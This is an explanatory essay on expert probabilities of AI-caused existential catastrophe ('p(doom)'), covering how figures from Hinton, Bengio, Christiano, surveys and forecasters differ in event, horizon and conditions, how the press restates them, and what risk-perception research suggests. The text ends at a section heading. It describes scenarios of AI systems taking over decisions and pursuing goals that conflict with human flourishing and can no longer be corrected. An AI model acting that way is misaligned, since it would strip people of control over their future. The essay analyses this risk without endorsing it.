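# How policymakers and the public hear expert probabilities of AI catastrophe

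## What the numbers are and where they come from

Since 2022, AI researchers, company heads, survey teams and forecasting groups have published probabilities that advanced artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. The term covers both human extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People who work on AI call one person's estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Published estimates run from zero to almost 100%. People who give estimates differ on what counts as doom, what period they have in mind and what they assume, and they often don't state these things.

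One of the most quoted estimates is Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In April 2025 he told CBS there was a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", as Fortune reported. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios news item, gives his estimate as a 10–20% chance that AI causes "societal collapse". *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*, GZERO Media's introduction to a podcast interview, has him warning that AI will "eventually destroy humanity itself", and gives no probability. These are different outcomes, since AI could take over without society collapsing or cause a collapse that people survive. On CBS Hinton spoke only of AI taking over, and put the chance well below one half.

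### A probability with nothing to count

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is stating a belief, but anyone can check it by counting how often it rained on the days given that forecast. If it rained on about three in ten, the percentages deserve some trust. An air-crash rate takes even less judgement, because it is the number of crashes divided by the number of flights.

The probability of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated from past cases, because nobody has a record of earlier civilizations that built advanced AI and how many of them survived. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find no historical precedents or close analogies from which to infer a figure. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, add that there is no standard method for calculating one. The figures people give are therefore subjective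 probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes that something will happen. A person who says 10% would be about as surprised by the catastrophe as by drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

Waiting will not do much to show which estimates were right either. If people are still running the world in 2100, that outcome will fit a 10% estimate of catastrophe almost as well as a 0.1% estimate, because the 10% estimate also gave survival a 90% chance. If they are not, there may be nobody left to check the estimates.

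*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton said on CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" and passing on a "gut feeling". Hinton had already called the number a wild guess on CBS sixteen months earlier, and "just gut" in an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett that The Singju Post transcribed. In the Bartlett interview, Hinton described one camp that is sure people will stay in charge and another, which includes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that is sure AI will wipe everybody out. Hinton thought both were extreme. Hinton gives a lower number than the second camp because people are still the ones building these systems, and Hinton hopes that enough research might find a way to make them safe.

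On CBS, Hinton said the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and he thought nearly all experts would agree. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), reports that Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026 that 10% seemed a reasonable figure, that 1% would be foolish, and that nobody knows how to work out a proper one. So the "10 to 20" should probably be read as meaning little more than "a serious chance, though not the most likely outcome".

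Other people reach their figure in steps. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that the probability of a catastrophic outcome was around 20%. His estimate included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so some other consideration must have lowered his figure.

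Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, write the steps out in full. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Let p₂ be the probability that such AI then takes over the important decisions, and p₃ the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing. There is also a slower route, in which the goals start out fine, drift or turn out to be mistaken, and nobody can correct them any more. Call the probability of that p₄. Then

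p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone with no idea about any of the four steps might put 0.5 on each, which gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, and who gives takeover a 30% chance, bad goals 30% and uncorrectable goals 50%, gets 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%. Growiec and Prettner chose these values as illustrations and warn readers not to attribute them to any real person. Still, two people who both say "20%" may disagree at every step, and one of them may have put 0.5 on each step only for lack of any idea.

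### Four kinds of source

The estimates most people hear come from named individuals, such as Hinton, who answer an interviewer or post online. These estimates are tied to the person's reputation and sometimes come with reasons.

Other numbers come from surveys of researchers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a mean probability of 14.4% and a median of 5% that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Both figures summarize the group, and quite possibly few respondents would give either as their own estimate.

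Forecasting tournaments and panels ask people for numerical probabilities, usually over several rounds. Some recruit superforecasters, people picked for their strong records of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Growiec and Prettner list the superforecasters' p(doom) at 0.38%, less than a fiftieth of Hinton's upper figure. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

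Public forecasting platforms let anyone post a probability and then combine the answers. On Metaculus, the example Growiec and Prettner use, the mean forecast in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Metaculus scores its users once a question resolves, which normally gives them a reason to be honest, but that incentive breaks down on this question. Growiec and Prettner pass on a warning that the forecasts probably lean optimistic, because "points won't matter if everybody dies" and users can therefore safely bet on survival.

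### Doom of what kind, by when, and on what condition

It is tempting to line these figures up and ask who is right. Often the speakers were not answering the same question.

Scribner's explainer notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. An estimate can depend heavily on which event is meant, as with those of Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2023 Christiano put 46% on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. Grey and Segerie list the 46% as Christiano's p(doom), in a column where most of the neighbouring figures have no event attached. Their sentence on the 2023 survey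 also shortens its event to "extinction risk", leaving out disempowerment.

Other speakers describe the outcome vaguely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance in September 2025 that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A year later, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the same company, was more specific, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Amodei's number is higher, but we can't tell from these two statements which of them is more worried about extinction.

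Each probability also has a time horizon, the period it covers, and Hinton's has shortened a lot. On *Newsnight*, according to 凤凰网, Hinton recalled first thinking of 30 to 50 years, later of 10 to 20, and now of perhaps ten years or even less. In a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, the figure was 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. So the percentage has hardly changed, but the claim has become more alarming. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over forty years is roughly a quarter of a percent a year, while the same chance over ten years is about 1% a year, four times as much. A reader who follows only the headline number would miss this change. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), written a month after the *Newsnight* interview, still gave Hinton's estimate as 10–20% "in the coming decades".

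The conditions attached to an estimate are the part most easily lost when people repeat it. In March 2026 Fortune gave Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI wipes out humans after the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities). If that is the right reading, anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive should give a lower overall figure. For example, a 20% risk given superintelligence and a 50% chance of superintelligence make an overall risk of 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026, also on the condition that someone builds superintelligence.

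Other estimates are conditional on development continuing unimpeded. Scribner's explainer reproduces a chart from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which the estimated likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 is 21.5%. The figure is close to Hinton's, but it covers only five years, is for "catastrophic harm", which need not mean extinction, and assumes that business continues on its present path. An expert who expected governments to step in could accept the 21.5% and still give a much smaller unconditional figure.

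The table traces six estimates to where the speaker gave them.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Horizon or condition | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within ten years of building powerful AI | Own essay; listed by Grey and Segerie |
| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated for the total | ABC, Australia |
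| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems take over | Not stated | CBS, quoted by Fortune |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within the next decade | Public post, reported by Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans | Perhaps ten years or less | BBC *Newsnight*, relayed by 凤凰网 |

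Printed lists often name more people but give less detail about each. Growiec and Prettner tabulate nine estimates and Grey and Segerie list twelve, but neither work gives the event, horizon and date for each figure. Both works, like Scribner's explainer, refer to a page kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Yet Growiec and Prettner list Hinton at 50%, while Grey and Segerie list him at 10–20%. Both figures are Hinton's. In June 2024, answering questions at METR, an organization that tests AI models, he gave more than 50% as his personal impression and 10–20% after allowing for what other people think. Anyone compiling a list has to choose between such figures, and readers are rarely told about the choice.

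### How the term reached the press

The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have coined "p(doom)" in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. For more than a decade it remained shorthand and something of a dark joke among the forum's readers and AI researchers.

Probabilities of AI catastrophe reached the general press in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in May Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about the technology. That month an *Independent* headline gave a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom" and attributed the figure to the "ChatGPT creator". The figure was Christiano's, rounded up, and "doom" stood for the broad category of irreversible mistakes. In July ABC was collecting researchers' figures, and *Fast Company* told its readers how to calculate their own. By December the *New York Times* was calling p(doom) a grim new metric for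 Silicon Valley.

Some people who had long known the term p(doom) were already tired of it. In January 2024 Isaac King posted an essay on LessWrong titled "Stop talking about p(doom)". Critics like King objected that nobody could tell which scenario, period or conditions a given figure assumed. Some suspected that quoting a figure mainly served to show that the speaker was among those who had thought seriously about AI risk.

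### Restating, binarizing, dismissing

After publication, a number tends to meet one of three fates, and sometimes more than one at once.

Restating a probability means rewording it in a way that changes the event, time horizon, condition or figure. Axios did this twice with Hinton's 10–20% estimate in September 2026, describing it as the chance of human extinction in one article and of "societal collapse" in another.

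Binarizing means turning a probability, or a spread of answers, into a yes-or-no claim. One example is GZERO Media's line that AI will "eventually destroy humanity itself." The claim that "experts are not worried" would be an example in the other direction.

Dismissing an estimate means refusing to treat it as information at all. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did this on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026, saying that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. Huang is right about that, and Hinton had conceded it on CNN a month before. But Huang also said, as Constantin reports, "All of his predictions have been wrong." This dismisses the estimate by treating it as a yes-or-no prediction. A 10–20% chance of something in the future is not a prediction that it will happen, and events cannot have refuted it yet.

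Hinton replied in the *Guardian* that he meant the figure to indicate a serious risk, not to be a specific prediction, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is a good guide to how to act if you believe the number, but it doesn't answer the complaint about where the number comes from, because Hinton has no equivalent of a bus company's crash records.

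## What research on other rare and severe hazards shows

In his remark about the bus, Hinton assumes that people who hear "10%" will weigh it as they would the odds of a crash. Psychologists have tested such assumptions since the 1970s, mostly with hazards that have historical records, such as cancer, floods, storms and chemical plant leaks. Some of their best-known results have held up better than others. Applying any of them to AI requires a further inference, because p(doom) is not based on such records and published estimates differ widely.

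### Fear and the size of the chance

Probability neglect, the idea that comes up most often, means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect*, a law-review essay written after the September 11 attacks, Sunstein (2002) used the idea to explain why people stop flying after a single crash and why they dismiss official assurances about a waste site.

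*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports an experiment in which some participants imagined taking part in a study that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. Participants named the most they would pay to avoid the risk. To avoid the $20 loss, the median person would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, fairly close to the expected loss. To avoid the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so a risk 99 times as large raised the price by less than half.

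Sunstein then ran his own test, asking 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students faced a risk of one in a million and others one in 100,000, and half of them also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The tenfold larger risk raised the average payment by 173% without the gruesome wording and by 81% with it. This difference is in the direction he predicted, but it was not statistically significant, so the experiment adds little evidence.

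The kiss in the title of Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper comes from a companion study that did not replicate. In the original, 40 people chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. Only 35% chose the kiss when the prize was certain, but 70% did when the chance of getting it was 1%, as if the size of the chance mattered less for the more exciting prize. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories reran published psychology experiments. This time 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when the chance was 1%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Klein and colleagues did not rerun the electric-shock study. However, the *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication for the whole paper and marks it "failed", so a reader could easily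 conclude that the shock result had been refuted too.

The 37 participants in *A shocking experiment* (2007) risked real electric shocks in two-hour sessions of 180 trials. They distorted probabilities when choosing between gambles, but by about as much as people in earlier studies who stood to lose money. This is evidence against the idea that pain or dread makes people especially likely to ignore probability. However, the participants got plenty of practice at telling one chance from another, which nobody gets with a global catastrophe.

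McGraw, Shafir and Todorov offered a rival explanation in 2010, arguing that the original result reflects a difference between money and everything else. People can easily take 1% of $20, but there is no obvious way to take 1% of a shock, so they settle on a price for avoiding shocks and adjust it a little for the probability. The two explanations lead to much the same prediction for AI, since a catastrophe is both frightening and without a price.

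*COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* (2024) recorded which pieces of information people opened before deciding on a vaccine. It counted probability neglect whenever someone looked up an outcome but not its probability, which was also available. For side effects, this happened in 15% of decisions by opponents of vaccination, 13% by neutral people and 9% by supporters, and the differences between the groups were not robust. Neglect in this literal sense therefore occurred in only a minority of decisions, though people can also look at a probability and still give it too little weight.

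It is harder to call this reaction a mistake with AI. Sunstein objects to people treating a 1% chance almost like a 99% chance when they could know which one they face. But he allows that when nobody can assign a probability at all, people might do well to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Someone who hears 0.38% from the superforecasters and 20% from Hinton, and then thinks mainly about extinction, may be using something like that rule. A critic who accuses this person of neglecting the probability of doom would first have to say which estimate the person should have used.

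*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on risk assessment, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers regularly have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. If the comparison holds, the lack of a frequency makes p(doom) an extreme case of an ordinary problem, and a listener who ignores the number altogether loses some information.

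### Small numbers that look alike

Even without strong feelings, people have trouble telling one tiny probability from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could tell how safe the plant was. Sunstein reports that when each person saw only one risk, the average insurance premium they would pay did not depend on whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million, even though the largest risk is a hundred times the smallest. Comparisons, such as deaths in car accidents, helped people judge the risk only when they were fairly detailed.

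A likely reason is that people struggle to judge a very small probability on its own. Most people know that one in 100,000 is worse than one in a million if they see both, but if they see only one, they just think of it as small. Seeing both doesn't solve the problem, though. In a British study of road injuries that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

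People's reactions to rare risks often jump rather than change gradually with the probability. Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people paid little or nothing to cover a risk below some threshold, and far more than the cover was worth above it. In another study, 90% of people who learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was about one in four million per trip said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. They seem to have treated the risk as zero, although it adds up over a lifetime of trips. In *High impact low probability events*, a review that drew on 109 papers, McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) likewise describe people as either overestimating rare disasters or dismissing them entirely.

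These experiments mostly used probabilities far smaller than anyone's well-known p(doom). *Big bang, low bar* argues that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, in response to critics who compare AI warnings to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an enormous harm with a minute probability. People deal with chances of around 10% whenever they look at a rain forecast. Kunreuther's result should therefore apply only to the lowest estimates. A listener might well find 0.38% (about one in 260) and 0.01% (one in 10,000) equally reassuring, though the first is 38 times the second.

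The finding about comparisons also applies to news reports, which usually give one person's p(doom) with nothing to compare it to, just as Kunreuther's participants saw a single risk on its own. A journalist could add a comparison, but the hazards available for comparison all have historical records, and AI catastrophe has none. Critics said the 1975 American reactor safety study misled people with this sort of comparison when it set nuclear accidents beside meteorite strikes.

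The best evidence on whether a clearer grasp of the probability would change what people want done concerns human extinction from any cause. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in 2022 how likely extinction was within a century, and how likely it would need to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. In a sample of 143 people in China, they were 15% and 40%.

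The researchers then tried to lower the probability at which people would give preventing extinction top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. Thinking about the city made extinction look worse by contrast, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on areas like healthcare and education, the two groups hardly differed (they averaged 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3). In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause. This did not change their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%.

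When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order. The simplest version of probability neglect, in which people attend only to how terrible an outcome is, predicts that it would come first. Coleman and colleagues think priorities may be fairly fixed, so that neither a new probability nor a new way of reasoning shifts them much. Their participants were thinking of nuclear war and asteroids as well as AI, and they were answering questions online, not hearing a warning from a Nobel laureate on television. Still, the study gives little support for expecting the public to give the risk higher priority when a well-known p(doom) estimate rises from 5% to 10%.

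Breaking a risk into parts can make it seem less likely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, describe this finding, which Karmarkar and Kupor demonstrated in 13 experiments. For example, people told that a flea bite carries a 58% chance of infection judge infection less likely if they also learn that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another and so on. The small percentages seem to lower their judgment of the total risk.

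People who explain p(doom) carefully often split the total into separate routes to catastrophe, as Growiec and Prettner's formula does with two. Readers who see the routes listed might give a lower probability than readers who see only the total. This effect doesn't depend on knowing a frequency, so it should carry over to AI catastrophe, although Karmarkar and Kupor did not test anything like extinction.

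### Dread and the unfamiliar

Paul Slovic and colleagues in Oregon set out to learn why the public and experts ranked hazards so differently. They asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 risk professionals to rank 30 activities and technologies by riskiness. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, the club members eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them twenty-second.

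*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) attributes the gap between expert and lay rankings of hazards to the different meanings each group gave to "risk". The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths a hazard causes in a year. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk also depended on other qualities of the hazard. When people rated 81 hazards on many such qualities, the ratings fell along two main dimensions. One was dread, which covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of harms and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. People judged hazards that scored higher on dread to be riskier and wanted government to regulate them more strictly.

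Sunstein reports experiments in which Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which makes people angry, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly doesn't. When the risk was identical, people felt much more threatened by the nuclear waste and were much more ready to act. Outrage affected their responses nearly as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the risk itself. Explaining the risk with comparisons to normal levels reduced this effect to that of roughly a 2,000-fold difference.

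AI takeover has nearly every quality on Slovic's dread list, and it is a new risk whose harm lies in the future. If Slovic is right, people should find it very risky whatever percentage they hear. But AI is also a familiar tool for writing emails and doing homework, and most of Slovic's hazards did not have both a harmless everyday form and a catastrophic future form under one name. Whether a listener thinks of the everyday tool or the future catastrophe could matter more than whether the speaker said 5% or 20%.

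The part of Slovic's account that concerns experts doesn't apply to AI. His experts could base their risk rankings on death counts, but AI researchers have no comparable data, so dread, optimism and familiarity may shape their estimates as well as the public's. The widest disagreement about p(doom) is among experts rather than between experts and the public.

### What people hear in "unlikely"

Many scientists describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each term a fixed range. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

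Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Readers' answers were closer to the middle than the panel's definitions. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. They also differed a lot from one another, partly in line with their politics and their views on climate change. Letting readers consult the panel's table of definitions was not enough to fix this, and printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence worked better. Budescu and a larger team later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern.

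In three experiments, Harris and Corner (2011) found that people read the same probability word as a higher chance when an event's consequences were worse. The experiments, reported in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, varied the severity of the consequences without changing how common that kind of event is. Earlier researchers had struggled to separate the two because severe events are usually rarer.

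On the panel's scale, the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would be "very unlikely" and Hinton's 10–20% would be "unlikely". Two effects would probably push readers who translate those words back into numbers above what the researchers meant. Readings drift towards 50%, and people read a probability word as a higher number when the outcome is severe, as extinction is. But people also read it as a lower number when the event seems rare, and AI-caused extinction would be unprecedented. These studies don't show whether the upward or downward effects would be stronger.

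Verbal probabilities also draw attention to either the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) asked people whether a patient should try a treatment. About nine in ten said yes when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, even though people gave the two phrases almost the same numerical probability. By the same logic, "there's a real chance that AI kills everyone" and "AI probably won't kill everyone" can both describe a 10% estimate but will leave people with opposite impressions. A headline writer can therefore make an estimate sound like a yes or a no without stating anything false.

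The verbal studies largely apply to AI too, because they measure how people read words. The remedy of printing numbers beside the words is harder to apply. The climate panel can print "above 90%" beside "very likely" because it has agreed on a range. No body could do this for AI, and a range that covered the published estimates would be too wide to be useful.

### Forecasts that people take as facts

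People misread even a probability as familiar as the chance of rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. New York was the only city where most people chose the forecasters' meaning, that it rains on three in ten such days. Many of the others thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day.

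People who make those mistakes read a statement about uncertainty as a plain description of tomorrow's weather. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues call this the deterministic construal error. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) showed people a forecast of a single temperature, with a bracket whose upper and lower values marked how far off the forecast might be. More than a third of them took the two values for the day's high and the night's low. The mistake was far rarer when the same range appeared as plain text. People apparently prefer to read a forecast as certain, and will do so if the format allows it.

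People can misread the probabilities in election forecasts, and this may affect whether they vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, gave more than 4,000 American adults a forecast for a hypothetical Senate race. Some saw the expected vote share, for example 55% to 45%, with a margin of error. Others saw the corresponding chance of winning, which in that case was 87%. People who saw the probability were more certain about who would win, and some of them mistakenly gave that probability when asked for the vote share. In another experiment, a game in which voting cost the players money, lopsided win probabilities made people less inclined to vote.

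Readers can mistake an 87% chance of winning for a vote share because 87% is also a plausible vote share. AI figures are ambiguous in the same way, since a percentage may be the chance of an event, the average of many people's answers or the share of experts who hold a view. Rounding a high probability up to certainty is less of a concern with AI, because most published estimates are below one half. But someone who reads 87% as "she will win" would presumably read 10% as "it won't happen".

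People also round probabilities up, as GZERO Media did in summarizing Hinton's view and Huang did in dismissing it. Because these examples already exist, this finding seems the safest to apply to AI. Daily weather forecasts give people some protection against such rounding, because they sometimes notice that it rained after a 30% forecast, but they get no such practice with AI.

### Admitting doubt and hearing experts disagree

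A speaker might worry that people who prefer definite answers will trust them less for admitting uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact on a topic such as migration or global warming. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others were told in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

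In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants play the manager of a road company who must decide each night whether to pay for salt. Those who received the probability of freezing along with the forecast temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who received only the temperature. They also coped better when the forecasts were inaccurate, presumably because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of freezing hasn't ruled out either outcome.

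The results of van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a numerical range reduces trust less than a vague verbal hedge. But they studied ranges around things that statisticians measure, where the source roughly knows the answer. Hinton's range of 1% to 99% indicates that he doesn't know the answer, so their results don't show whether he loses trust by calling his estimate a wild guess.

People seem to react worse to disagreement among experts than to technical uncertainty, such as error ranges. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, sorted published experiments by the kind of uncertainty they tested. Technical uncertainty tended to have positive effects or none, while expert disagreement tended to have negative effects, for instance on how much people believed the science. The public sees both kinds in p(doom) estimates, but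 the disagreement is much more visible.

In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, Viscusi (1997) gave subjects one risk assessment from government and another from industry, varying across subjects which source gave the higher figure. Sunstein reports that people treated the higher figure as more informative whichever source it came from, which Viscusi called an "irrational asymmetry". Sunstein suspects that any talk of a danger, even if reassuring, makes people picture the worst case, and he concludes that giving the public a wide range of assessments might not help.

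For AI, some of this pull towards the high number could occur even if readers were rational. A reader who trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% and Hinton's 20% equally and takes the plain average gets about 10.2%, which is half of Hinton's figure and 27 times the superforecasters'. The plain average of two estimates that differ by a factor of fifty is always about half the higher one. A reader who instead averages the orders of magnitude, by multiplying the two figures and taking the square root, gets about 2.8%. Neither method is obviously right, and few readers will use either on purpose. Viscusi's subjects gave the high figure more than equal weight, so if they are any guide, a public that hears both numbers should end up nearer to Hinton's.

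There are reasons to doubt that it would. Viscusi's subjects saw two figures for the same hazard on the same page. People who follow AI in the news can choose whom to listen to, and may have opinions about Hinton and Huang before either gives a number. Coleman and colleagues' participants must have heard alarming things about extinction, but their median estimate in the United States was still 5%.

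### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025 the public watched the estimated probability of an asteroid impact rise and fall almost daily. A telescope in Chile, part of a survey that looks for dangerous asteroids, had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. When that chance passed 1% in late January, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice, as its rules require for any object wider than about ten metres.

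| Date in 2025 | NASA's impact probability | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | About 1.2% | 1 in 83 |
| 7 February | 2.3% | 1 in 43 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 1 in 32 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 in 360 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1 in 25,000 |

The 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It passed the 2.7% that the asteroid Apophis had reached in December 2004, before further observations ruled out that impact as well. The European Space Agency's separate estimate peaked at 2.8%.

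Reporters handled the number quite well. Most gave the percentage, the year and the asteroid's size, and many added that it would probably miss. But headlines called it a "city killer", which describes the damage it could do and not the odds of a hit. Reporters then covered each update as the chance rising, doubling or breaking a record, much as they would cover a storm getting closer. Within a week of the peak, they were reporting that NASA had all but ruled out an impact and the Earth was safe. A reader who had followed only the headlines could reasonably feel that the astronomers had raised an alarm and then taken it back.

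They hadn't, as the way they calculate the figure shows. After a few weeks of observations, astronomers know an asteroid's orbit only approximately, so their prediction for 2032 is a long line of possible positions with the Earth somewhere on it. To simplify, suppose every point on the line is equally likely. The impact probability is then the width of the Earth divided by the length of the line. The Earth is about 12,800 kilometres wide, so a line 413,000 kilometres long gives a probability of 3.1%.

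New observations shorten the line. If the line shrinks by half, the probability doubles to 6.2% if the Earth is still on it and drops to zero if it is not. On these assumptions the two results are equally likely, and their average is 3.1%, the probability before the new observation. So the estimate on each date was as good as the data allowed. Such a rise usually ends in a sudden fall. In January, weeks before the peak, the European Space Agency had told the public to expect this.

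When the asteroid had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, NASA's online risk table also showed a 96.9% chance that it would miss. Out of a hundred asteroids with that probability, about 97 should miss. A single miss therefore can't show that the forecast was wrong, or that it was right, because a miss would also be likely under a forecast of 0.1% or 10%. The forecast has to be judged by its method, which astronomers have used on thousands of other objects and which other astronomers can repeat from the same data. By the middle of 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon in 2032 had risen to about 4%, but this drew much less attention.

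The asteroid's impact probability was subjective in the same sense as p(doom), since it described what astronomers knew while the asteroid's course stayed the same. But astronomers had an agreed way to update the number on new evidence, which AI researchers lack. Two agencies working independently differed by three tenths of a percentage point at the peak, while well-known estimates for AI differ by tens of points. When the asteroid's number fell, anyone could ask which observations had caused it. If a prominent researcher's p(doom) fell from 20% to 2%, the cause might be a safety result, a new definition of doom or a change of mood, and the public would have no observation to inspect.

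People probably react to a falling estimate of AI risk much as they do to a falling estimate of asteroid risk. After the asteroid's estimated chance of impact fell, anyone could say "experts said 3% and nothing happened", which sounds like a refutation. People can dismiss estimates of AI risk in the same way, and there is even less evidence to answer them with, because nearly all the estimates predicted a year without catastrophe.

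## How surveys of AI researchers were reported

A survey of AI researchers produces hundreds or thousands of different probabilities, so a reporter has to choose one figure to represent them all. These surveys have led to the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that AI will cause human extinction, and to the claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk. Both claims are based on real answers, though they seem to contradict each other.

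### "Half of AI researchers"

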